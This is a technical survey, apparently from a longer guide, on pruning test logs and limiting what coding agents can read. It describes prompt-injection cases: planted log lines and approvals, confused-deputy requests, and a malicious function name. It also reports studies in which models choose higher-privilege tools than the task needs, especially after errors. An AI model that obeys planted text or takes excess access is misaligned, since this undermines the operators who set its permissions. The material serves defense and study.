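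*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses this arrangement. Its grader runs in a separate container and receives only the agent's committed code. Discarding the output matters because the agent's code runs next to the tests and could print their contents. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests finished web services only through HTTP requests, so the service never needs the test files. The payment team could test refunds the same way.

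The held-out tests should check the same requirements as the visible ones in different ways. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which is unrelated to the tool by Alonso and colleagues, shows the agent the main test of each rule and holds out variations, such as an order exactly at the refund threshold. Because hiding every test would make the task hard to specify, *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, provides visible tests for most tasks and keeps stricter ones for the final score.

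Test results can help an agent even when they show little more than pass or fail. Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro call a tool that ran the hidden tests and returned only whether they passed and, if not, the phase in which they failed. The model completed seven of 56 services, compared with two without the tool. In one failed task, it stopped trying after nine rejections.

Agents repair more of their mistakes when feedback is more detailed. In experiments by Cuadron and Gupta, agents repaired a tenth to a third of their mistakes in one attempt when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test. Two models also received repeated rejections without test names, and they needed about three rounds to match the effect of naming the tests once.

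Occasional false rejections do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten at random, the share of 20-step projects that agents completed fell by at most two percentage points. A slightly flaky held-out test is therefore tolerable, though the team should still fix it.

### What repeated verdicts give away

Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the agent stops at its first pass, k submissions have only k + 1 possible outcomes, so together they reveal at most

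log<sub>2</sub>(k + 1)

bits. For 20 submissions, that is 4.4 bits. A verdict that lists which of 40 tests failed can reveal up to 40 bits each time.

The amount of detail in the message also matters. Suppose a held-out test expects one of 1,023 possible amounts. An agent that learns only whether its guess is right may need about a thousand attempts to find the amount. If it also learns whether each guess was too high or too low, it needs at most ten.

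An agent can also pass by luck, without learning anything about the tests. If each wrong fix has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 14% after three attempts and 64% after 20. A pass on the twentieth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct fix than a pass on the first, so the team should limit submissions and record how many the agent used.

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants can tune their models to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a remedy, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best, so entrants learn almost nothing from small changes. A test host that reports the share of held-out tests passed could follow the same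 rule.

The mathematical guarantees don't carry over directly, since they assume a large random sample and a team may have only a few dozen handwritten tests. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also found that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. Starting ten new agents on the same repair has a similar effect if each gets its own allowance of verdicts, so the limit should apply to the repair as a whole.

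The team also has to write a new held-out test each time the agent is shown an old one. In the production mode of *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, a hidden test that fails becomes visible so the agent can work on the fault. This is sensible when the goal is a correct refund rather than a fair score.

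## Cutting test output and logs down to the evidence

Failure records are easy to produce when the test framework writes its results to a structured file. But builds, package installers and set-up scripts print free text, and an agent that runs a command in its own shell gets everything the command prints. The harness then has to prune the text, removing whatever the current step doesn't need.

The evidence can be something other than a failed assertion. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) sorts 567 CI failures from 103 Python projects into 12 types, including formatting, dependency and configuration errors. If a build fails because it installed the wrong version of a library, the important line is in the set-up output, which a filter designed for assertions would remove.

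| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet reporter | Test results | One character per passing test, details of failures | Set-up scripts still print everything |
| Structured reporter | Test results | A file with one entry per test | A crash before the tests finish leaves no file |
| Removing passing tests | A log that shows where each test begins | Output of the failing tests | An earlier test that passed caused the failure |
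| Merging duplicates | Any log | One copy of each repeated line, with a count | Hides the one copy with a different value |
| First or last lines | Any log | A fixed number of lines | The cause is in the middle |
| Keyword search | A log and a list of words | Matching lines | The evidence uses other words |
| Comparison with a passing run | Two logs | Lines found only in the failing run | Drops a useful warning that both runs printed |
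| Filtering code | A stored log and a script | The script's result | The script looks for the wrong thing |
| Masking | The agent's history | The history with old output replaced by short notes | The agent has to run a command again |
| Summary | A log or the history | A new, shorter text | Omits or changes an exact value |
| Trained pruner | One output and a question | Lines that a model judges relevant | Returns a plausible but wrong passage |

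### Simple filters

Keyword search can leave out relevant lines and return irrelevant ones. In the payment example, the amounts might appear in the line `assert 9.99 == 10.00`, with "AssertionError" on a later line. A search for "error" would return the later line but not the amounts. It would also return error messages from passing tests that trigger errors on purpose, such as a test that the service rejects a refund larger than the payment.

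*LogSage* (2025) describes a system for diagnosing CI failures that searches the log for keywords, keeps the end of the log, removes repeated line patterns and compares the log with those of recent successful runs. The comparison matters most because CI runs usually follow the same steps, so most lines in a failed run also appear in a successful one and can be filtered out. The filter has to ignore times and process numbers, or nearly every line will look new. It should also report lines that are missing from the failed run, because a step that silently didn't run may be the cause.

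For *LogSieve*, two researchers labelled 14,646 lines from 20 failed Android builds as relevant or irrelevant to the cause of the failure. Removing the irrelevant lines cut the logs' token count by an average of 40%. Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced them with about 97% accuracy. *LogSieve* seems to have split the data by line and not by project, so accuracy could be lower on an unfamiliar project.

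The labelling rules treated timestamps and dependency downloads as irrelevant, which is reasonable for most failures. But diagnosing a refund test that fails only just after midnight requires the timestamps, and diagnosing a build with the wrong library version requires the download lines. A fixed rule can't allow for such cases unless it uses information about the failure.

In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) report on a filter for pytest, a common Python test framework. On 24 test outputs, the filter removed 31.9% of the text but kept only 56.1% of the items they had marked as essential, and some of the lost lines were from stack traces. A more cautious version removed 15.3% of the text and kept 99.2% of the essential items. The cautious version is clearly better because it keeps nearly all the evidence while still removing about half as much text as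 the first.

### Filtering with code

An agent can also write its own filter. The harness saves the log as a file, the agent runs a command or script on it, and only the result enters the context. This is more flexible than a fixed rule because the agent can change the filter as its theory of the fault changes. A script can also combine logs. For example, it could read ten nightly logs and return only the time and result of the refund test in each, which would show the midnight pattern in ten lines.

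Filtering test output while the tests run is riskier than filtering it after it has been saved. If an agent pipes the output into a command that keeps the last 20 lines, many shells report only whether that second command succeeded, so the harness may record a success even though three tests failed. Saving the output first avoids this and lets the agent look at a different part of the log without rerunning a 12-minute suite.

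Automatic pruning can also interfere with the agent's own filters. In an early trial by Weinberger and Hozez, a compression tool replaced search results with a ranked summary. The agent had sent those results to a shell command that counted matches in each file, and the command processed the summary as ordinary search output. One answer was `src/8` instead of a file name. This problem caused all the agent's genuine failures in that trial, where its success rate was 93.3%, compared with 100% in every other version tested. The problem stopped once the tool left output unchanged whenever another program would read it.

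### Masking old output or summarising it

Filters act on new output, while masking and summarising shorten what is already in the history. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared masking with summarising on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its masking method kept the agent's reasoning and commands but replaced any tool output more than ten turns old with a note, such as the number of lines omitted. Its summarising method had a model condense 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged.

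| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, masking | Solved, summaries | Cost, full history | Cost, masking | Cost, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
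| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five setups. The only statistically significant changes in success were the two losses in the last row, where summaries did worse than masking.

Summaries cost more partly because they made sessions longer. With Qwen3-Coder, sessions averaged 13% more turns with summaries than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, since each one covers a new stretch of history and can reuse little of the cache.

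Combining the two methods did better than either alone in a smaller test of 50 tasks. The harness masked old output throughout and summarised only when 43 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The combination lost its cost advantage when the harness summarised at the shorter intervals used in the main experiment.

The ten-turn window doesn't suit every harness. In OpenHands, another coding agent, it sharply reduced performance, and the researchers had to tune the window before masking matched summaries again. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, so ten turns contain less useful information.

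The halved costs may not hold at late-2026 prices, because masking breaks the cache like any other edit to the history. On Claude Fable 5.2 with a ten-turn window, removing the payment example's first log at call 12 would cost $0.48 more than it saved. A real session would also have smaller outputs to mask, and masking each one could break the cache again at a different call. Masking several old outputs at once would reduce this cost.

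### Trained pruners

A trained pruner is a small model that chooses which lines to keep. Two numbers describe its performance on an output. If G is the set of lines the agent needs and P the set the pruner returns, then

recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

compression = 1 − (tokens returned / tokens received)

Returning the whole log gives perfect recall and no compression, while returning nothing gives the reverse, so neither number means much alone.

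*Squeez* (Kovács, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task. A pruner receives one tool output and a short question, such as a request for the stack trace that explains an import error, and must return the smallest block of original text that the agent should read next. The benchmark has 11,477 examples from 27 kinds of tool, mostly run on real code projects. A large model wrote the questions and marked the correct lines, and a manual review left 618 examples for testing.

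Kovács trained a 2-billion-parameter model and compared it with simple rules and with larger models that had not had this training. One of the rules was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the question.

| Method | Recall | Input removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squeez, 2 billion parameters | 0.86 | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters, untrained for the task | 0.75 | 92% |
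| Kimi K2, untrained for the task | 0.53 | 94% |
| Same 2-billion model before training | 0.53 | 82% |
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 0.22 | 90% |
| First 10% of lines | 0.14 | 91% |
| Random 10% of lines | 0.10 | 91% |
| Last 10% of lines | 0.05 | 91% |

On the benchmark, keeping the last lines did worse than keeping random ones. The rule would probably do better on test logs, which often end with a list of failures. Only 546 of the benchmark's examples are test output, compared with 3,768 file reads, and the end of a source file is rarely the important part.

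The trained model's mistakes were usually near misses, such as returning a related commit or the right failure with extra lines around it. When an output contained no answer, it correctly returned nothing in 80% of cases, compared with 7% for the larger Qwen model. An agent that asks about a version conflict that doesn't exist would therefore be less likely to receive unrelated database errors.

A recall of 0.86 is impressive at this level of compression, but Kovács scored single outputs, not finished repairs. The average doesn't show whether the missing 14% would matter. A lost line might be a repeated warning or the only record that the test received 9.99.

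Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, did test complete repairs. They first measured where an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent its tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Reading files and folders took 76.1%, running programs and tests 12.1%, and editing 11.8%. They therefore designed their pruner for file reading. The agent adds a question to its reading command, such as how the code handles authentication, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters gives each token a relevance score. The score of line j is the average over its tokens,

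s̄<sub>j</sub> = (1 / |T<sub>j</sub>|) Σ s<sub>t</sub>

where T<sub>j</sub> is the set of tokens in the line and s<sub>t</sub> is the score of token t. The pruner keeps the lines whose average is above a threshold. If the agent leaves out the question, it receives the whole text.

With Sonnet 4.5, the pruner cut the cost of a task by 26.8% and the average number of rounds from 51.0 to 41.7. The gains in tasks solved were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 50 tasks, the agent solved 64% with the pruner, 62% (one task fewer) with the full text, and 56% when a model summarised what it read.

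The same team later published mixed results for the pruner on two other models in *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows below show these results and count only input tokens, while the first two rows count all tokens.

| Model | Solved of 500, full text | Solved of 500, SWE-Pruner | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 | 360 | −23.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 277 | 283 | −38.3% |
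| MiMo-V2-Flash | 326 | 347 | +14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 341 | 320 | −8.0% |

With MiMo, the agent solved more tasks, but its extra calls used more tokens than the pruner saved. With Qwen, it used fewer tokens but solved 21 fewer tasks. The original savings are therefore a poor predictor of savings with a different model.

The newer pruner adds a small component to the agent's own model. As the model reads an output, the component uses the model's internal values to decide which lines to keep for later calls. On the same 500 tasks, this method used 7.4% more input tokens with MiMo and 13.5% fewer with Qwen. With Qwen, the agent also solved six fewer tasks than with the full text. The method needs access to the model's internal values, so customers can't add it to closed models such as Claude.

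Neither version would be an obvious choice for the payment logs. The original doesn't prune test output, and a test framework already records which tests failed. A trained pruner is more useful for text that lacks this structure, such as a long build log or an unfamiliar source file.

### What a missed line costs

When pruning removes a line the agent needs, the agent may search again, reread a file or rerun the tests. If s is the amount pruning saves, p the chance that it removes something necessary, k the number of extra calls this causes and c the cost of a call, pruning saves money on average only if

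s > p·k·c

In the payment example on Fable 5.2, using failure records instead of full logs saves $2.18 with perfect caching. An extra call with the short history costs about $0.05, mostly for a 1,000-token reply, so the agent could make around 40 extra calls before the saving disappeared. Cutting the first set of records in half would save only about $0.01. If that cut removed the expected amount, one extra call to find it would cost five times what the cut saved.

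Cutting a short output is also more likely to remove something important. Wang and colleagues point out that wrongly removing a few lines is catastrophic in a five-line output but negligible in a 300-line one, so they gave their newer pruner the number of lines in each output.

Weinberger and Hozez measured how compressing tool output affected real bills in 2,848 Claude Code runs on 103 tasks. Their most aggressive compression tool removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, yet the average bill rose by 6.8%. The agent spent slightly less on searching, then more on diagnosis and testing. The success rate didn't change detectably.

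Pruning could save little on these tasks. Tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, because runs averaged fewer than five turns and the harness's own instructions made up most of the input. In the payment example, by contrast, the logs make up 180,000 of the 190,000 tokens in the final prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence against trimming a 60,000-token log, but it is a good reason to leave short outputs untrimmed.

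Compression can also help or hurt on longer tasks. *Active Context Compression* (2026) tested an agent that decided for itself when to compress its history. The agent used 22.7% fewer tokens over five hard tasks, and 57% fewer on the best one. On another task, it discarded useful context during trial and error and had to explore the same code again, which added to its token use.

Pruning parts of an agent's input other than tool output has equally mixed effects. *SHARP* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) removed tools and instructions from several harnesses. In one shopping task, removing an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives cut token use by 74% without changing which products the agent chose. In a system that answers questions from scientific papers, removing the tool for submitting an answer raised the cost, because the agent found an answer but couldn't submit it and kept searching until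 it reached its limit.

A filter that keeps only the errors in a test log would remove a line such as "4,000 passed", because it contains no evidence about a fault. After a successful repair, the agent would then receive an empty result and might run the whole suite again to find out what happened. A filter should always keep the final count and report how much it removed.

### Keeping the full log within reach

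A harness can make mistakes in pruning much cheaper by keeping the original. It saves the full log to disk and gives the agent the short version with a pointer to the rest:

```
run 1: 3 failed, 3997 passed
failure records: 3, shown below
full log: run-1.log, 4310 lines
```

If a record isn't enough, the agent can search the file or ask for particular lines. This can make up for a log that was cut too far, as in Oin's tests on CI logs. The run number matters because the payment agent produces three logs, and a search in the wrong one would show a failure the agent has already fixed. The harness should also limit the length of each reply, or one command could put all 60,000 tokens back into the history.

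In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, Chen and Shi (2026) tested a more automatic version made by their company, Paritok. This version compresses file reads and tool output to about a quarter of their length and attaches a reference to each. The agent can use a recall tool to get the exact original, which stays in the context for one call before the compressed text replaces it again.

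In one test, the agent had to change a single setting. Compression kept the value, so the agent never used the recall tool. When it had to replace several lines exactly, it recalled the original twice, because the compressor had joined a function's opening lines into one. An editing tool that looks for an exact match would have rejected the altered text.

When Chen and Shi removed the recall tool, the agent tried to reconstruct the original by searching and rereading files. The run took 46 turns and cost $1.85, 3.2 times as much as with recall. That ratio is rough, since the same task with the same settings took 7 to 18 turns in their other runs. Their estimate that a recall wastes only the compressed copy also seems too low. If the agent needs an extra call to request the original, the customer also pays for the history and another reply.

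Letting the agent recover saved output partly undoes the protection of a short context. If the agent can open `run-1.log`, it can read the database password in it, so the team should redact the saved copy before giving the agent access.

### Pruning is not a security filter

Pruners keep what is relevant, and a secret can be relevant. If the payment tests can't connect to their database, the line with the host, user and password is the best evidence in the log. A keyword search for "connect" would keep that line, and a trained pruner probably would too.

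A filter that drops log lines also found in a passing run would remove a password if every run prints the same line. If the team creates a new password for each run, the line changes and the filter keeps it. The filter is also likely to keep a line planted by an outside user if it first appeared in the failing run. Such a line also looks relevant if it gives advice on fixing the error.

Protection is also limited because these methods remove text only after the agent has read it. With a ten-turn masking window, the payment harness would still send the password 27 times, instead of 39 without masking. The newer pruner from Wang and colleagues lets the agent read each output in full once before shortening it, so the agent could still follow a planted instruction.

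A model that summarises the whole log reads every secret and planted line in it. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider receives those secrets even if the summary leaves them out. Summarising was also the most vulnerable to planted text of the tasks Pandey and Bhujang tested. A summary can also hide where advice came from. For example, "The recommended fix is to run this command" looks like the summariser's own conclusion, while the original line would show that someone typed it into the amount field.

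A pruner that only selects lines can't reword an attacker's text. SWE-Pruner's scoring model can't add words, but the model Kovács trained writes out the lines it selects, so it could in principle change them. The harness can check that every returned line appears in the original log and reject any that doesn't. This check would catch an invented line but let through a genuine one that contains a password or an attacker's command.

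## Limiting what each agent can read to its purpose

Pruning selects lines by relevance, regardless of who will read them, while an access policy limits what each reader can see according to its job. For example, the software that runs the payment tests needs the database password, but the agent that repairs the refund code doesn't. Purpose limitation means that data supplied for one stated purpose isn't used for others.

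### What a context grant contains

"Context grant" here means permission to receive specified information for one task. The grant for the agent that repairs the refund code might contain the following.

| Part | The code fixer's grant |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair the three refund failures |
| Source | The test host's results for this repair |
| Fields | Test name, location, assertion, stack frames, approved values |
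| Recipient | The code fixer and the provider that runs its model |
| Lifetime | Until the repair ends, or two hours at most |
| Onward use | May quote test names and amounts in the pull request; may not save anything to memory |

The provider is a recipient because it gets every token the code fixer gets. Onward use needs its own row because permission to read something doesn't determine where the agent may send it. A developer might let an agent see a customer's payment dates to diagnose a fault but object to the agent including them in a public pull request.

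### From request to expiry

A program outside the model, the policy checker, enforces the grant:

1. The agent requests certain fields from a source and gives a reason.
2. The checker compares the request with the grants for the current task.
3. If a grant covers the request, the checker fetches the data and returns only the permitted fields.
4. The checker records the time, the task, the recipient and the names of the fields.
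5. When the task ends or the time runs out, the checker refuses further requests under that grant.

The checker should be ordinary software because nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data and then never runs its contents as code. It would be hard to build defences against memory attacks on that feature if it worked only some of the time.

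The checker should also get the task and the recipient from the harness, not from the request. Otherwise, a model that had read planted instructions could give another agent's identity in its request. The record should leave out the values themselves so that it doesn't become another copy of them.

When an agent's access expires, it can no longer read new text, but the text it has already received stays in its history. The dependable way to remove that text is to end the agent's session, though the provider may still keep a copy for its usual retention period.

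### Other routes to the same data

Giving an agent only 1,500 tokens achieves little if it can fetch the other 58,500 another way. An agent with a general shell can open any file that the shell's account can open. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends replacing standard commands with narrower ones built for agents. Its example is `find`, which searches for files but can also run a program on each one. An agent that only needs to search can have a version that can't run programs.

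Shared memory is a less obvious way for an agent to get information it doesn't need. If every agent loads the same memory file, the code fixer sees any password another agent saved there, even without requesting it. A broad credential can also expose too much, since the token the code fixer uses to push changes may also let it download the CI logs of every project in the company.

An agent can also get data it isn't allowed to read by asking another agent for it. This is a confused-deputy attack, in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to read the phone's location but obtains it through the settings app. A code-fixing agent could do the same by asking a log-reading agent for the raw log.

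Ji and colleagues therefore count messages between agents as actions. An action τ is an escalation if

τ ∉ T<sub>q</sub>

where T<sub>q</sub> is the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request q. They acknowledge that T<sub>q</sub> is often unknown in advance. Their system, SEAgent, works from approximations instead. Developers label each agent, tool and database with security attributes, and rules outside the model allow a path between them, block it or ask the user. It stopped every attack in the benchmarks they used.

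### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents prefer narrow tools when a team leaves broad ones in place. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent had up to five turns. A run counted against the model if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

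Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The table shows seven models' rates for coding tasks and for tasks where the broader tools exposed more data than necessary.

| Model | Coding tasks | Data-exposure tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 25.4% | 38.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.8% | 24.2% |
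| MiniMax-M2.7 | 59.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7% | 54.5% |

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it chose one after a narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The standard is strict, since a person might also use an administrator's tool after two others had failed. But such errors are routine in test repair. If the tool that returns failure records times out twice, an agent with a shell can open the saved log.

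Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of excess privilege. In one small Qwen model, this training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but use of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools helped, but less so once those tools had failed. Training aimed specifically at excess privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's overall rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Newer models may well do better than these, but a team can still avoid relying on the model's choice by withholding the broad tool.

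Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a way to do this without removing the tool for good. The harness shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool lies on the shortest safe route to the goal and

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

where s is the set of facts established so far, R the facts the tool needs in order to work, and α the approvals it requires. A tool that opens the full payment log might need a saved log and a person's approval for that run. Until both exist, the model can't call the tool, whatever it has read.

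In their tests, this stopped all unauthorised exposure of risky tools, and the agents still completed the tasks that needed those tools. The protection failed when planted text could set an approval, so a log line that reads "full access approved" must not be able to set one.

### AgentSandbox and short-lived agents

In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a design that builds in expiry by using a short-lived agent for each task. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, has no direct contact with outside services, and starts the short-lived agents. Each of these begins with no personal information and has to get whatever it needs through a data minimizer. If a release looks riskier than the task justifies, the minimizer can withhold the information and have the agent ask the user for a justification.

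A firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between the short-lived agent and outside services. A response filter then checks the result before the persistent agent reads it. When the task is finished, the system ends the short-lived agent and discards its context, including any planted instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. The figures below are averages across the four settings.

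| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Choosing tools before starting | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stopping at a suspected injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The text of the paper gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence, but that is the completion rate under attack.

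AgentSandbox has the best balance in this table, though the attack always took the same form and didn't adapt to the defence. The comparison covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the data minimizer contributed. The minimizer's policies are prompts that the system refines by trial and error, which makes them less dependable than fixed rules. Fixed rules are usually flexible enough for test repair, because failure records have the same fields on every run.

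### Separating the planner from the reader

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One of their six patterns, the dual LLM, divides the work between two models. The planner has tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a reader without tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's output in variables, which the planner can use by name without reading their contents.

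Suppose a build of the payment service fails and only the free-text log gives the reason. The planner asks the reader which file is at fault, and the software stores the answer as `$FILE`. The planner can have a tool send `$FILE` to the developer who owns it. But the planner can't repair the file without seeing its contents, so a repair agent has to read something that came from outside.

For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a strict format the safest option. The reader turns untrusted documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this list, so it loses the explanations and examples. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that even a 30-character limit is safe. He suggests that an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`,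 which refers to a command that deletes files.

A log reader can use a stricter format because its answers come from known sets. It could return one of the project's file names, a line number and one of a dozen types of failure. An attacker could still make it name the wrong file, which would waste the code fixer's time, but couldn't use it to send the code fixer text of their own.

Context minimization, another of the paper's six patterns, means removing the user's prompt after use, which is narrower than the name suggests. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message, and then lets the model write a reply from the query's results. Willison found this pattern slightly confusing but concluded that it should work if the returned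 data can't include any of the original text.

The payment team could do the same with a bug report from an outsider. One model would match the report to a test name, and the code fixer would receive the name but not the report. The code fixer would therefore lose any useful details in the report, such as the currency in which the refund went wrong.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along when software copies, combines or summarises it. If z comes from x and y, its label is

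ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. For trust, anything partly untrusted is untrusted. For secrecy, a label can list who may read the data, and combining two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If the test runner and log reader may read the log, and the log reader and code fixer may read the failure records, then only the log reader may read a summary of both.

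In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, the planner writes a small program before it sees any untrusted data. As the program runs, each value carries a label. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the label lists the sources that influenced the value and the components that may read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, but the planner may open them. Opening one marks the whole context as untrusted, and a policy engine outside the model then blocks consequential actions such as a bank transfer. The planner can often avoid opening a variable by having a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about it.

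No real injection in AgentDojo succeeded with the label checks on. Without them, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
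| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. Test repair is similar, since the test output has to determine what the agent edits. A team that labelled all test output untrusted and treated every edit as consequential would block every repair.

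### Label creep and approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that tables like this one are unfair to label checks, because the ordinary agent acts as if a person had approved everything it did, while the protected agent gets no approvals. They instead count the approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes.

The PRUDENTIA system tells the model about the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. With PRUDENTIA, a person can also endorse a piece of text once, whereas FIDES might need approval for each action that follows, such as ten approvals for an email containing ten tasks.

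An endorsement is useful only if the person reads the text first. Short records make this more practical, because a developer can read a 500-token failure record in a minute or two but is unlikely to read a 60,000-token log before clicking "trust".

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another way to recover some of the lost tasks. Its system, ELBA, lets an agent keep using tools after reading untrusted text, within the limits the labels set. With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with policies off, so the test doesn't show which is more secure.

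Labels also tend to spread, an effect called label creep. Once an agent has read sensitive data, everything it produces carries the sensitive label, whether or not that data influenced it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without running a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

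Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents, instead of scattering them, lowered that share in every arrangement tested. Using more agents also lowered it. But if every agent can talk to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links to monitor, which is 6 for four agents and 190 for twenty. Routing messages through a central agent needs fewer links but exposes that agent to every other agent's labels. No arrangement removed the loss entirely, so a system also needs a safe way to lower a label.

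One remedy is to keep only the labels of data that influenced a tool call. The method in *Sightline* (2026) removed more of the surplus labels than any of seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature could justify a less restrictive label, for instance on a code change from an authenticated maintainer. It also recommends adding labels to least-privilege access control rather than replacing it. For the payment service, a short list of permitted fields is much easier to build than a system that tracks every value.

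### Customer data in test fixtures under the GDPR

For personal data, purpose limitation is also a legal requirement. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The UK GDPR has the same provisions.

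In the payment example, the customer gave an email address to receive receipts. Someone then copied it into a fixture to test refunds, and an agent now receives it while repairing code. Testing a payment service may be compatible with the purpose of running one, depending on the circumstances and safeguards. Necessity is harder to show, because the rounding of a refund doesn't depend on an email address, and a made-up address would work as well. The law still applies if the company replaces the address with a code but keeps a table that links the code to the customer.

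The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied both principles to agents in January 2026. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Harnesses append full logs for much the same reason. The ICO compares managing an agent's access to personal information with least privilege, and says that the organisation stays responsible for what the agent does with the data. Among the risks, it lists organisations defining purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. "Software development" would probably be too broad a purpose for a grant, while "repair the three refund failures" is specific enough to check.

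The ICO's report has limited legal weight because, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes, the ICO explicitly says it isn't guidance. The report also doesn't discuss test fixtures, so applying it to them takes some inference.

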